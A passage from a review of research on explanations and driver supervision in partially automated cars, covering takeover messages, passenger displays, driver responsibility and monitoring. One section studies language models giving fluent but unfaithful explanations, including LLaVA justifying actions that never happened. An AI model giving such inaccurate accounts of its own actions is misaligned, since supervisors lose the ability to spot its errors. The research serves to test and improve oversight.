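The poor message is true, grammatical and official-sounding, but so vague that it would apply equally well to a snowstorm, a speed camera or sheep on the road. The usable message omits most of the numbers in the log but keeps the two that the supervisor can act on, the speed and the time left.

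A level 2 driver can see the fog but can't tell that the car no longer detects the lane lines, so "Lane lines not detected. Hold the wheel" would be a better message than a warning about fog.

The usable message has 23 words, which take about nine seconds to speak at 150 words a minute. That is acceptable when the road works are half a minute away, but with only ten seconds left, the driver would still be listening as the car reached its limit. The message would then have to give only the place and the instruction: "Road works, take over!"

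An experiment by Wright and colleagues (2018) supports keeping the explanation this short. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiment compared three messages: "take over control", "crosswalk ahead", and "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians". Drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after "crosswalk ahead", which named only the place, than after either of the others.

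### Giving the reason afterwards

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a study by Haspiel and colleagues in which drivers preferred an explanation just before the car acted to one just after. Other studies in the review found that people want explanations mainly in risky moments. Drivers have the least time to listen in those moments, so one option is to give a short cue at once and the full reason later.

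Körber and colleagues (2018) explained each takeover request 14 seconds after issuing it. After several takeovers, the explanations had made no difference to trust or acceptance, but people felt that they understood the system better. Matsuo and colleagues point out that the explanations covered the cause and effect of each request but not the system limitation behind it, and that nobody checked whether people's understanding was correct.

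They tested this with 45 people, aged 22 to 28, who drove a simulated level 3 car that could not handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. Beforehand, all of them read a manual that listed these limits among others that never came up. The car issued a takeover request ten seconds before it reached a limit. One group heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the trigger, as in "Thick fog, take over!" A third group heard the trigger and then, five seconds after switching the automation back on, a ten-second explanation, for example that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles in fog too thick to see more than 40 metres ahead.

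The scenarios were designed so that a driver who heard only "Take over!" could easily mistake the reason. A sharp bend might come with thin fog, which the car could handle, or thick fog with a gentle bend. After 13 such stretches of road, the car approached another sharp bend in clear weather and failed to ask the driver to take over. It then switched itself off, and drivers who did not take over within about 1.5 seconds hit the guardrail.

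| What drivers had been hearing | Median score on a 13-question test of the limits | Took over before the car switched off | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over!" | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Trigger only | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Trigger, then the reason | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The trigger alone improved people's test scores but hardly changed what they did. The reason seems to have changed both scores and behaviour, and drivers who heard it did not report a higher workload. The groups were small, so the gap in crashes between the last two rows could be luck. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. The gap in early takeovers is more convincing, because chance would produce one at least as large only about 3 per cent of the time.

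The manual had given everyone the same facts, but the third group heard the reason eight more times, each time after encountering the limit on the road. This is consistent with earlier findings, cited by Matsuo and colleagues, that owners' manuals did little to help drivers decide when to take over and that drivers tended to forget what they had learned in advance.

The test was fairly easy, however. The final bend had the same radius as one the drivers had met four stretches earlier, and road signs showed how sharp the bends were. The drivers also had no other task, so they could watch the road as a level 2 driver should. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a limit that engineers already know and can state in a sentence, but not that they would notice a failure nobody had described to them.

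### Explanations for passengers

At level 5 there is no supervisor, and Tekkesinoglu and colleagues note that explanations may then serve trust and comfort more than safety. *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) reports four experiments on level 5 passengers, conducted between 2019 and 2021. The experiments are useful for comparison because they separate how an explanation affects people's feelings from how it affects their understanding.

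The first experiment compared five ways of conveying what the car was doing: light, sound, text, vibration and a miniature picture of the surroundings. The light and the miniature picture improved passengers' experience, but only the light made them feel more in control. None significantly improved their understanding, and vibration, which can't easily convey a reason, made it worse.

The second experiment tested when to give explanations. Two groups of 20 watched a recorded drive on screens around a mock car. One group saw explanations during the drive, through a combination of light, text and graphics laid over the road. The other got them only afterwards, from a phone app. Explanations improved understanding in both groups, and both ended up giving the experience similar, only neutral ratings. More of the passengers who had live explanations found the car's reactions clear (12 of 20, against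 5 of 20), and fewer found the app helpful (6, against 14).

For a passenger, an explanation after the drive is a fair substitute for a live one. A supervisor needs to know during the drive what the car has missed, although Matsuo's results suggest that explanations given afterward can still prepare the supervisor for the next failure.

The third experiment is a reason to interpret the others cautiously, because people felt more in control even though the car's driving had not changed. Forty-two people watched a film of a drive, chose a "moderate" or a "racy" driving style, and then watched the same film with different engine sounds, colours, moving lights and graphics. On a five-point scale, the feeling of control rose from 1.88 to 3.00 in the moderate group and from 2.15 to 2.54 in the racy group. The moderate group also felt safer. Some of these increases may come from having had a choice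 or from seeing the film a second time, since no group watched it twice without the effects.

None of these passengers had any control during the drive. At level 5 the illusion of control may be harmless or even pleasant, but a level 2 driver who feels safer because of blue lights has been misled. Designers who test an explanation only by asking people how they feel could easily confuse harmless reassurance with misleading reassurance.

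### Fixed text or answers to questions

The designer of a fixed message has to anticipate what the supervisor will want to know. A system that answers questions avoids this problem, and language models have made such systems fairly easy to build. Molaei and colleagues compared the two approaches in their second study, in which 83 people watched six films of crashes and near-crashes and took a quiz about each one. Some people saw no explanation. The others read a fixed text, questioned a language model playing the part of the car, or did both.

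| Explanation | Median score on what happened | Median score on how such cars work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 64 |
| Fixed text | 65 | 64 |
| Questions and answers | 58 | 64 |
| Both | 65 | 68 |

The fixed text helped people understand what had happened. Being able to ask questions did not help significantly, either alone or in addition to the text. People who could only ask questions would not ask about things they had missed, such as the pedestrian. Only 42 per cent of this group's questions were about the events in the film.

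The comparison favours the fixed text somewhat, because the same expert notes supplied both the text and the quiz answers. The text was also a long paragraph that people read at leisure after the film ended, and no driver could absorb that much on the road. But the main point should carry over to supervisors. They have even less time to think of the right question, so the car should give them the important facts without being asked.

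Asking questions may be better suited to general learning. People who had both the text and the answers scored highest on how automated cars work, although the difference from those with no explanation was not quite significant. People could reasonably ask such questions in a parked car or during a long quiet stretch at level 3, but the answers would have to be right. The language model was 95 per cent accurate about the events in the films, but on other questions it was 61 per cent accurate for one group and 48 per cent for the other. It was a version of GPT-3, which was old when the study appeared, and current models would probably do much better.

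### When the car does not know that it has failed

Explanations are hardest to design for silent failures, in which the system does not detect its own error. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, it has no information from which to explain the failure. A display that always shows what the car has detected can still help, because the driver may notice that something is missing from it.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulated level 2 car. One version of the display drew coloured boxes on the view ahead around everything the car had detected. Another drew a green line along the path the car planned to follow for the next three to five seconds. A third combined the two, and a quarter of the drivers had neither. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked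 vehicle. No alarm sounded, and the only clues on the display were a missing box, a green line running straight through the hazard, or both.

The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, raising their self-ratings by 0.61 on a questionnaire with a maximum of 7. Awareness was significantly lower with the combined display than with the boxes alone, possibly because the combined display was cluttered. The green line instead raised trust, by about 16 points when the average was 46, and the combined display raised it by about 21.

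It is less clear whether the displays helped drivers take over. Drivers took over in about 85 per cent of the events, and the type of display made no significant difference. Wang and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which the displays raised drivers' awareness and more aware drivers took over more often. Their statistical model supports this, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably remember having been alert. The findings about darkness are also uncertain, because awareness at night is lower in the results table but higher in the discussion.

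More worryingly, drivers who could see the car's planned path trusted the car more than those who could not, even though both groups had watched it fail repeatedly without warning. It is useful for drivers to know what the car is about to do, but a smooth green line also makes the car look competent. The boxes seem better for a level 2 driver, who has to check the car against the road.

Schneider's fourth experiment tested milder failures. In an online study, 113 people watched a five-minute drive in a level 5 car that sent them chat messages, and another eight took the drive in a real car with a hidden driver. The first three events were routine. In the other three, the car waited for a pedestrian who did not want to cross, queued behind parked cars and stopped for a stop sign on an advertising poster. Its messages presented these mistakes as correct decisions, for example "I have spotted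 a stop sign."

After each event, the online participants said whether they would have liked to take over. They said yes in 72 per cent of cases when the car had failed (243 of 339) and 22 per cent when it had not (74 of 339). Some could ask for more detail, usually a picture with the relevant object outlined. Having this option made people feel more in control, but it made no difference to whether they wanted to take over after a failure (71 per cent with the option, 73 per cent without) and did not improve their experience of the failure.

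Schneider calls this an information dilemma, because the messages that make a car easier to understand also expose mistakes that the passenger can do nothing about. The dilemma largely disappears for a supervisor who can act. A level 2 driver who reads "stop sign" and sees a poster learns at once that the car is wrong, and can press the accelerator. If that driver wants to take over, the explanation has worked. The fourth experiment therefore shows a limit on how much explanations can comfort a passenger, but is weaker evidence of how much they can help a supervisor. The wish to take over was also hypothetical, and all three failures came at the end of the drive and involved a tedious stop.

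Participants asked for more detail after 46 per cent of the failures and 26 per cent of the routine events, and Schneider suggests using such requests to detect failures. One request would be weak evidence. If one event in 100 were a failure, it would raise the chance that the car had just failed from 1 per cent to only about 1.8 per cent. But if many passengers asked about the same poster, the operator would have good reason to look at it.

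### Whether the explanation matches the computation

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the action. "I have spotted a stop sign" would be faithful if the car had mistaken the poster for a sign, even though it was false about the road. A supervisor needs explanations to be both faithful and accurate about the world. A faithful explanation lets the supervisor find out when the car has made a mistake.

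Fluent explanations can hide this, because a language model can describe a road scene sensibly without access to anything the car computed. A separate model given the car's camera images might have recognised the poster as an advertisement and given another plausible reason for stopping, such as heavy traffic. The passenger would then have received a more believable explanation but learned nothing about the error.

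In the second study by Molaei and colleagues, a person drove the car, so there was no driving computation to explain. A language model answered questions as if it were the car, using the experts' notes. When someone asked why the car had come so close to the vehicle in front, the model answered that its attention had been on communication. This answer probably came from a note that the human driver was distracted. The 95 per cent accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with the notes, which is appropriate for a study of what people learn from explanations, but it does not measure whether explanations are faithful to a driving system's computation.

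Atakishiyev and colleagues propose trick questions as a simple check on a system's explanations. For example, when the car is turning right at a green light, the tester asks why it is turning left. A sound system should correct the mistake and then explain why the car is turning right. They tried this on five recorded traffic scenes with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. It gave correct explanations in reply to ordinary questions but failed on the trick ones, justifying actions that never happened.

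A newer model may well pass this test, but passing only shows that its answers match what the car visibly did. An observer on the pavement could give matching answers without knowing what caused the car's action. To find out whether the stated reason is the real one, a designer has to change the supposed cause and see whether the car still does the same thing.

Suppose a car slows down in fog and a language model produces the plausible message "Slowing to 50 because of the fog". To check this explanation, the designer replays the scene in simulation with and without each possible cause.

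| Fog | Road works | Speed the car chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50 km/h |
| No | Yes | 50 km/h |
| Yes | No | 70 km/h |
| No | No | 80 km/h |

The car's speed would be the same without the fog, but would rise to 70 without the road works. The message is therefore unfaithful, even though there is fog and the car does slow down for fog on other occasions. A driver who believed the message would expect the car to speed up when the fog cleared.

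The last two rows are included because causes can overlap. If fog alone also limited the car to 50, removing either cause alone would leave the speed unchanged, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that neither mattered. The tester would have to remove both to see the speed change. Ten possible causes give 1,024 combinations, so in practice a designer would test the stated reason and its most likely alternatives. Edited scenes can also mislead, because the software may react to traces of the editing.

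It is easier to build the message from the values the car used to decide. In the log line above, the software chose the lower of two limits, so a template can name the one it chose. A language model can smooth the template's stiff sentences, as long as a check confirms that it has not added or changed a reason. This works less well when a single large network turns camera images directly into steering, because the log then doesn't contain the reason. Replaying altered scenes may be the only one of these checks still available in that case.

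Designers should test the explanations on recordings of the car's known mistakes and count how often a reader can spot the mistake from the message. If the messages sound equally sensible whether the car was right or wrong, they are no use for supervision. When the designer can't establish the reason for an action, the message should state only the action, such as "Slowing to 50", which is less helpful than a good explanation but true whatever the cause.

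## Getting an informed supervisor to act

A driver can receive a clear and faithful message and still not brake. For the message to work, the driver must notice it, understand what it means for the next few seconds, treat the problem as theirs to deal with, and intervene in time.

Suppose a level 2 car is following a van on a motorway when the van changes lanes and reveals a broken-down car. The display shows an empty lane because the assistance has not detected the broken-down car. A driver who is reading a phone will miss the display. A driver who sees it may not realise that the empty lane means the assistance has missed the car. A driver who does realise this may still wait for the assistance to brake, as it has done all afternoon, and one who decides to brake may decide too late.

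Losses at each step multiply. Suppose 95 per cent of drivers notice a message, 90 per cent of those understand it, 90 per cent of those treat the problem as theirs, and 80 per cent of those act in time. About 62 per cent of drivers then avoid the crash. Making the message impossible to miss would raise that figure to 65 per cent, while raising the share who act in time from 80 to 95 per cent would bring it to 73 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real drivers don't always follow the steps in order, since a person can brake by reflex before understanding anything. But improving only the display may do little to reduce crashes.

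### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Human Factors*) reports three test-track experiments in which Volvo researchers staged a situation much like the broken-down car. The 106 drivers supervised automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

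The experiments included reminders to supervise, which kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers did not understand that they needed to act. The drivers could still have understood the instructions. A driver can know that the system sometimes fails without believing that it is failing now, and half an hour of faultless driving is strong evidence that the car will handle whatever comes next. The instructions gave drivers general knowledge of the system, but they also needed to know when it could not handle the situation in front of them.

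With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 per cent. The figure also combines cars with bags, and a driver might reasonably care less about hitting a bag. People on a test track may also assume that the organisers won't let them get hurt. These limits make 28 per cent a poor estimate of what would happen on a public road, but the result still shows that a driver who is watching may not intervene.

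*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a driving-simulator study, supports this. It compared people's reactions to hazards when they drove themselves and when a level 2 system drove with their hands off the wheel. With the system on, they made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision. Most drivers anticipated the hazard when driving manually, but they were more likely to react to it when the system was on. In one event, the time at which they first looked at a pedestrian also differed significantly, but according to the paper this may be a false positive. Much of the delay therefore seems to arise after drivers have seen the hazard.

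In *Development of a Modular Tool for Safety Assessments of Human-Machine-Interaction*, Wiggerich, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, uses roundabouts to explain how automating the easy part of a task can make the rest harder. BMW's 2019 assistance system can slow down by itself before a roundabout, which its 2016 version could not. Drivers who brake themselves feel the car slow and decide whether to stop or go as part of the same action. When the car brakes, they lose that feeling and have to decide separately, at a speed they did not choose. The system may also slow down earlier or more evenly than they would, which makes it harder to tell a fault from a difference in style. Wiggerich does not claim that the feature is dangerous.

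This suggests a more specific use for state information than reminding drivers to watch. Drivers cannot learn from a reminder or an advance instruction that the car has missed a particular obstacle. They might learn it from a display of what the car has detected, if they notice that the obstacle is missing. Explaining each takeover request afterwards, as Matsuo and colleagues did, might also weaken drivers' expectation that the car will cope, because it gives them repeated experience of the car's limits. Neither approach has been tried after half an hour of faultless driving, when that expectation is strongest.

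### Accepting the job without always doing it

Tesla gave an unusually blunt warning to drivers who received Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a level 2 system that can make turns and follow a route off the motorway. The company told them that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they had to keep their hands on the wheel, pay constant attention and be ready to act immediately.

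*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed 103 interviews, averaging 78 minutes each, with people who used FSD Beta and Autopilot, Tesla's older level 2 system. The study applied the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. It looked at whether drivers knew that they had to stay alert with their hands on the wheel, were ready to correct the car, and accepted moral responsibility for what it did.

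They found only agreement on responsibility. Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which includes the same analysis, quotes a driver who expected to lose in court if he tried to blame Autopilot. Another driver said that if he wrecked the car, it would be his fault and not Tesla's.

Their accounts of how they drove varied more. With FSD Beta, many described keeping a foot near the brake or choosing a grip that would let them stop a sudden turn of the wheel, and one called the experience "hyper aware". On the motorway with Autopilot, several relaxed, and one admitted to looking at the scenery and enjoying the ride. Some ignored collision warnings when they judged the other vehicle was far enough away. Others hung a weight on the steering wheel so the car would register a hand. Suryana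 concludes that neither system is fully under meaningful human control, partly because drivers become less ready to intervene as their confidence in the system rises.

A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel clearly knows the instruction to keep their hands on it. The interviews are therefore useful evidence that drivers can be told what to do, and even agree with it, without doing it. They are less useful for estimating how common such behaviour is, because the participants came from online Tesla groups, Tesla had selected the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, and the original interviewers had not set out to measure meaningful human control. People who agree to a long interview about their car may also know more about it than most owners, and may want to appear responsible.

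The contrast between the two systems is also hard to interpret. Drivers may have been more alert with FSD Beta because they trusted it less. But they also often used it in towns, where any driver has more to watch for, and Tesla collected data from their cars to confirm that they could keep using it, which gave any driver who knew about the checks another reason to pay attention.

### What makes a driver feel responsible

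*Who's in charge?* (Erhardsson and Lidander, 2020), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, distinguishes objective responsibility, which comes from the law and the driver's manual, from subjective responsibility, what drivers feel responsible for. The Tesla drivers knew their objective responsibility well. The thesis is about subjective responsibility in cars that offer both level 2 and level 4 automation, where a driver might be responsible for everything on one stretch of road and nothing on the next.

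Erhardsson and Lidander, working with Volvo, reanalysed an earlier study of inexperienced users and interviewed frequent users of an automated system. They found that how responsible people felt depended on the driving environment, how much control they had, and their trust, experience and expectations. Drivers could also feel different kinds of responsibility, such as responsibility for keeping people safe or for monitoring the situations they didn't trust the car to handle.

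Erhardsson and Lidander then designed two sets of symbols to show drivers what they were responsible for, and concluded that a symbol was not enough by itself. The test was limited, because people judged both designs in an online survey and one of them again in interviews. The pandemic had forced the researchers to cancel their plan to let people experience levels 2 and 4 in real traffic. Still, the result is what you would expect from their other findings, because a symbol can show who is responsible but doesn't change the road, the driver's trust or how much the driver has to do.

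Wiggerich expects a similar problem for a different reason, the diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present who could help instead, and they often put in less effort when they work in groups. He argues that a level 2 driver similarly shares the work of watching the road with a machine, and may therefore watch less. This argument rests on an analogy. Drivers may well treat the machine as someone else who is handling the task, even though it is not a bystander who might also feel responsible. Wiggerich thinks that telling drivers clearly what their role is can do no more than support them, and that a design that keeps them involved throughout the drive is more promising.

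If responsibility diffuses because nobody expects to answer for the result, making people answer for it should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Automation bias includes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid's advice even though more reliable information contradicts it. People who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors than people who were not.

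Applying this to driving takes some care, because participants in an experiment know they will soon have to answer for what they did. Drivers are legally accountable only if something goes wrong, which almost certainly won't happen on any one journey. A car could imitate the experiment by showing drivers, at the end of each trip, when it needed correcting and how quickly they corrected it. That would make them answerable for supervising well rather than for crashing. It might also annoy them, and accountability is unlikely to help a driver who watched the road but still did not see the need to act.

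Whether the supervisor feels in control also matters. Suryana cites research in which people's sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling an action, declined as automation increased. He also cites research which found that people are less willing to accept moral responsibility for an action they feel they did not cause.

One proposed remedy is to tell the supervisor what the system is about to do. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, with participants supervising a simulated aircraft. The messages improved both acceptance of the system and performance, and the researchers see such messages as a way to maintain the supervisor's sense of control.

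The benefit is less certain for drivers. In the level 2 simulator study by Wang, He and colleagues, a line showing the car's planned path raised trust in a car that kept failing. Schneider's level 5 passengers felt more in control although they had none. A display that makes drivers feel more in control helps only if it also shows them something they can use to correct the car.

### Felt responsibility and behaviour

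Erhardsson and Lidander assume that people who feel responsible will act more responsibly. A simulator experiment in Suryana's dissertation, which he ran with A. George, allows a partial check of this assumption. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and steered a car along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. They had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles. In each of eight automated drives, the automation failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered towards the rider without warning.

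In half of these drives, the driver and the automation could both steer at the same time. This is called haptic shared control, and it lets drivers feel through the wheel which way the automation is steering. In the other half, which used traded control, only one of them steered at a time. A firm push on the wheel switched the automation off for a second, after which it gradually took back the steering unless the driver pushed again.

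After every drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. With shared control, they rated having sufficient control and feeling safe about one point higher. They also reported understanding the car better and working better with it. They reacted sooner when it headed for the motorcyclist. But their ratings of responsibility were only about 0.3 points higher, which could easily be due to chance.

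The results did not confirm either of the researchers' predictions, that people who overrode the car more often would feel more responsible, or that people who moved it further from its planned path would. With shared control, people who reacted later reported slightly more responsibility, the opposite of what a designer would want. However, this was one of 63 comparisons between ratings and behaviour under shared control. Three of them reached the usual threshold for significance, about as many as would be expected by chance.

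Participants' written answers suggest why the ratings barely changed. Some felt less responsible with traded control because they could leave the wheel to work by itself. One felt less responsible with shared control because the wheel seemed to force certain moves. Either kind of control can apparently reduce a driver's sense of responsibility. If both effects are real, they would partly cancel out in the averages.

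Suryana concludes that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The experiment supports this fairly weakly, because a study of 24 people can easily miss a real relationship. Every automated drive also contained a failure, and the participants had been warned that failures were possible, so they had little chance to become complacent. Besides, tracing requires a person to understand what the system can do as well as to feel responsible for it.

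The conclusion is still right, for a simpler reason found in the Tesla interviews. A weight on the steering wheel can produce the same reading as an attentive driver's hand. Even a well-timed swerve doesn't show whether the driver had been watching all along or just happened to look up in time.

### Responsibility and perceived danger

Doctoral candidates at Delft submit short propositions with their dissertations and must be ready to defend them. One of Suryana's is that the only way to keep a human operator feeling responsible during automated driving is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. He offered this for debate and did not measure it, but if it were true, it would have uncomfortable consequences for designers of these displays.

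His own evidence partly supports it. The Tesla drivers said they were more vigilant with the system they thought was riskier. In the simulator, participants said they felt more responsible while overtaking and less responsible on a monotonous straight road or in light traffic. Distrust of the car also made them feel more responsible.

The word "only" is harder to defend. Simulator participants also mentioned moral and legal accountability as reasons for feeling responsible, and one acknowledged being responsible even when not steering. Tesla drivers who relaxed on the motorway still said that any crash would be their fault. Perceived danger seems to have affected these drivers' readiness to act more than their acceptance of responsibility. The proposition would fit the interviews better if it were reworded to "drivers stay ready to act only while they sense danger".

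Even the reworded version creates a dilemma. Most minutes on the road are uneventful, so a truthful display would not make drivers feel continuously in danger, and they would soon notice if it exaggerated. The strict monitor constructed earlier would prompt drivers far too rarely to keep them on edge, and nearly all of the loose monitor's prompts would be false. Staying "hyper aware" for a whole journey might also be more tiring than driving.

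Drivers may feel responsible mainly when their contribution matters, and danger is probably secondary. One simulator participant felt less responsible after realising that the car could complete the manoeuvre without help. In a dangerous moment, the driver's contribution obviously matters, while on an empty road it seems not to. If this explanation is right, designers could keep drivers feeling responsible by giving them something useful to do, without frightening them. The two explanations imply very different car designs, but no experiment has separated them.

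### Monitoring the driver

Instead, carmakers mostly have the car check whether the driver is paying attention and give a reminder if not. Some cars measure the slight force of a hand on the steering wheel. Others use a camera to track where the driver is looking, which is necessary if the system allows hands-free driving. If the driver does not respond to the first reminder, the car usually gives stronger ones and finally turns off the assistance.

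Users describe this sequence in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. One driver sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or making a phone call. The car would beep, then "kick you out" and tell the driver to take over. Another found it very hard to register hands on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off, because the same pressure does both.

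As the first driver's experience shows, the last step turns off the assistance just after the car has classified a driver as inattentive, when they are least prepared to drive. The threat of losing the assistance may encourage drivers to pay attention beforehand. But once the reminders have failed, it would be safer for the car to slow down and stop, if it can, than to stop steering, and the lockout could come afterwards.

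Drivers can also easily defeat steering wheel checks, as the drivers with weights showed. Wiggerich argues that sensing physical activity is insufficient anyway, because a level 2 driver's main work is mental. He notes that in the 2016 Florida crash, Autopilot could not effectively detect the driver's inattention and intervene. The NTSB found that the driver's pattern of use suggested he had misunderstood his role and relied too much on the system.

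A camera is harder to fool with a weight, and it can detect a driver who is looking down at a phone. But the drivers in the Volvo experiments who crashed with their eyes on the obstacle would have passed a check of where they were looking, and may have passed a check of their hands too. Monitoring can show that a driver is in a position to notice a problem, but not that the driver expects to have to solve it.

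Reminders also take time to work. If a camera system first beeps after the driver has looked away for five seconds, a car at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres before the beep, and about 60 more if the driver needs two seconds to look up and brake. A shorter delay would catch more of these lapses but would also interrupt drivers who were checking a mirror or a road sign. Reminders are therefore better at discouraging habits, such as reading or making long phone calls, than at preventing a particular crash.

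Ford's BlueCruise, a level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain motorways, monitors the driver with a camera. In early 2024, Fords with BlueCruise switched on ran into stationary cars at night in San Antonio and then in Philadelphia, killing three people in total. Suryana and colleagues group these crashes with earlier ones involving Autopilot, as cases in which neither the driver nor the system responded adequately to a visible obstacle. As in the test-track experiments, there was a stationary car in the lane and the automation did not deal with it. This similarity alone doesn't show that the drivers were looking at the road and waiting for the car to brake. They could equally have been distracted, tired or impaired, and each of these would call for a different remedy.

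Suryana recommends several layers of checks instead of relying on the steering wheel, and suggests adapting reminders to the situation. His interviews imply that reminders should be stricter on motorways, where drivers trust the system and relax, and less frequent in towns, where traffic already keeps them alert. This is counterintuitive, since one would expect the most reminders where driving is hardest. It makes sense if reminders are meant to make up for missing attention, but he has not tested it. Drivers may also decide that reminders are pointless if they get the most where the car performs best.

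### The case against human monitoring

All of these measures try to make people better at supervising an automated driving system, but some critics think nobody should be given that job. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) told a conference on automated vehicles that more than fifty years of studies had shown that even highly trained people cannot monitor for long periods and then rapidly take control. He favoured fully automated cars, which he thought would greatly reduce deaths, but he objected to the stage before them, when the car does nearly everything and a person has to watch.

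Drivers have less time than pilots to deal with an emergency, and less training for it. An airliner in trouble is usually miles up, so its crew may have several minutes to work out what is wrong, while a driver has one or two seconds. Pilots also practise emergencies in simulators, often every six months, but most drivers get no further training after passing their test. The Dutch driving examiners the Delft group consulted pointed to a similar gap.

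Like Bainbridge, Norman blames engineers for automating whatever they can and leaving people the rest. He would start from what people do well, such as recognising patterns, dealing with the unexpected and setting goals, and give the machine the precise and repetitive work. The driver might continually decide where to go, where to turn and how fast to travel, while the car controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes. He calls this "collaboration, not supervision". The car would still have to give the unobtrusive feedback he had asked for in autopilots, especially when it neared its limits.

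Wiggerich cites a meta-analysis in which higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people perform worse when the system failed. It recommended keeping the operator involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over. The quicker reactions with shared steering in Suryana's simulator are consistent with that recommendation.

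But a driver who is involved in the drive may still not be ready for an emergency. Someone who has just chosen the middle lane and 110 km/h may be thinking about the route when a broken-down car appears. Choosing a speed every few minutes gives people no practice at braking suddenly, and they would still have to notice that the car had missed something. The test-track crashes suggest that keeping hands on the wheel doesn't guarantee readiness either. Sharing the steering may help more, because the driver can feel when the car starts to go the wrong way. A driver who only rests a hand on the wheel to satisfy a sensor gets no such warning. Norman's proposal is a good direction for design, but he did not test a car built on it.

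Training would also help drivers who do not know what their car can't do, and Norman is right that they get very little of it. It is less likely to solve the problem of expectation, since the Volvo drivers had instructions about the system's limits and many still crashed. Practising actual failures might do more than hearing about them, as it did for the drivers who had each takeover explained, but reliable cars rarely fail, so drivers get few chances to practise.

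Taking the supervisor out of the car would not necessarily end supervision. Santoni de Sio and colleagues expect automation to redistribute the demands on people and create new ones, and they mention driverless pods that a person might monitor continuously from a distance. That person could not look through the windscreen or feel the car slow down. Moving the job to an office therefore answers Norman's objection only if the car can stay safe without help until someone has had time to understand the problem.

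The best argument for partial automation is that even poor supervision can be worth having. Suppose one level 2 system makes 100 dangerous errors in a million kilometres and its drivers fail to catch 2 per cent of them, which leaves 2 crashes. An improved system makes only 10 such errors, but its drivers have grown complacent and miss 10 per cent. That leaves 1 crash, even though the drivers are five times as likely to miss an error. The improved system would lose its safety advantage only if they missed 20 per cent or more.

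Norman accepts part of this. He expects partial automation to reduce accidents overall, but fears that the remaining ones will be large. Whether a real system makes driving safer overall has to be measured on the road. The reply also doesn't show that blaming drivers is fair. Drivers of the improved car are less likely to catch an error because the system has given them so few reasons to expect one, so a missed error is weaker evidence of carelessness.

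## Testing whether the information improves supervision

A carmaker that adds a display to a level 2 or level 3 car needs to know whether the display helps drivers supervise better. The cheapest test is to let people try the display and then ask whether they trust the car and find the display useful, but their answers can be badly misleading.

### Why ratings are a poor test

A trust rating means little unless we know how reliable the car is. If the car fails often, a display that raises trust has probably done harm. A single rating at the end of a drive can't show whether trust rose and fell with the situation, as it should. People also don't always act as their ratings suggest. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) cite earlier work to this effect in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, so they measured trust by how often people followed the machine's advice.

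Ratings of usefulness have the same weakness. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested people on logic questions from the American law school admission test, which they answered with help from an AI. Among people who saw explanations written by an expert, 63 per cent said the AI's help was useful, against 45 per cent of those who saw only its answer and its confidence. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but a developer who had run only the survey would have judged the explanations a success.

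People's confidence in their own decisions is no better as a test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, yet they became more confident. Self-reports can also show no effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale whether or not people got an explanation, and their ratings of their own reliance did not differ reliably either, though they may still have acted differently.

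Designers should still ask drivers what they think of a display, because drivers who hate it will switch it off. But their answers measure whether they will put up with the display, not whether it improves their supervision.

### What to record instead

A proper test needs some episodes in which the car is about to make a mistake and the driver should intervene, and others in which the car is driving correctly and the driver should leave it alone. Because the experimenters set up the episodes, they know which kind each one is and can count both necessary and unnecessary interventions.

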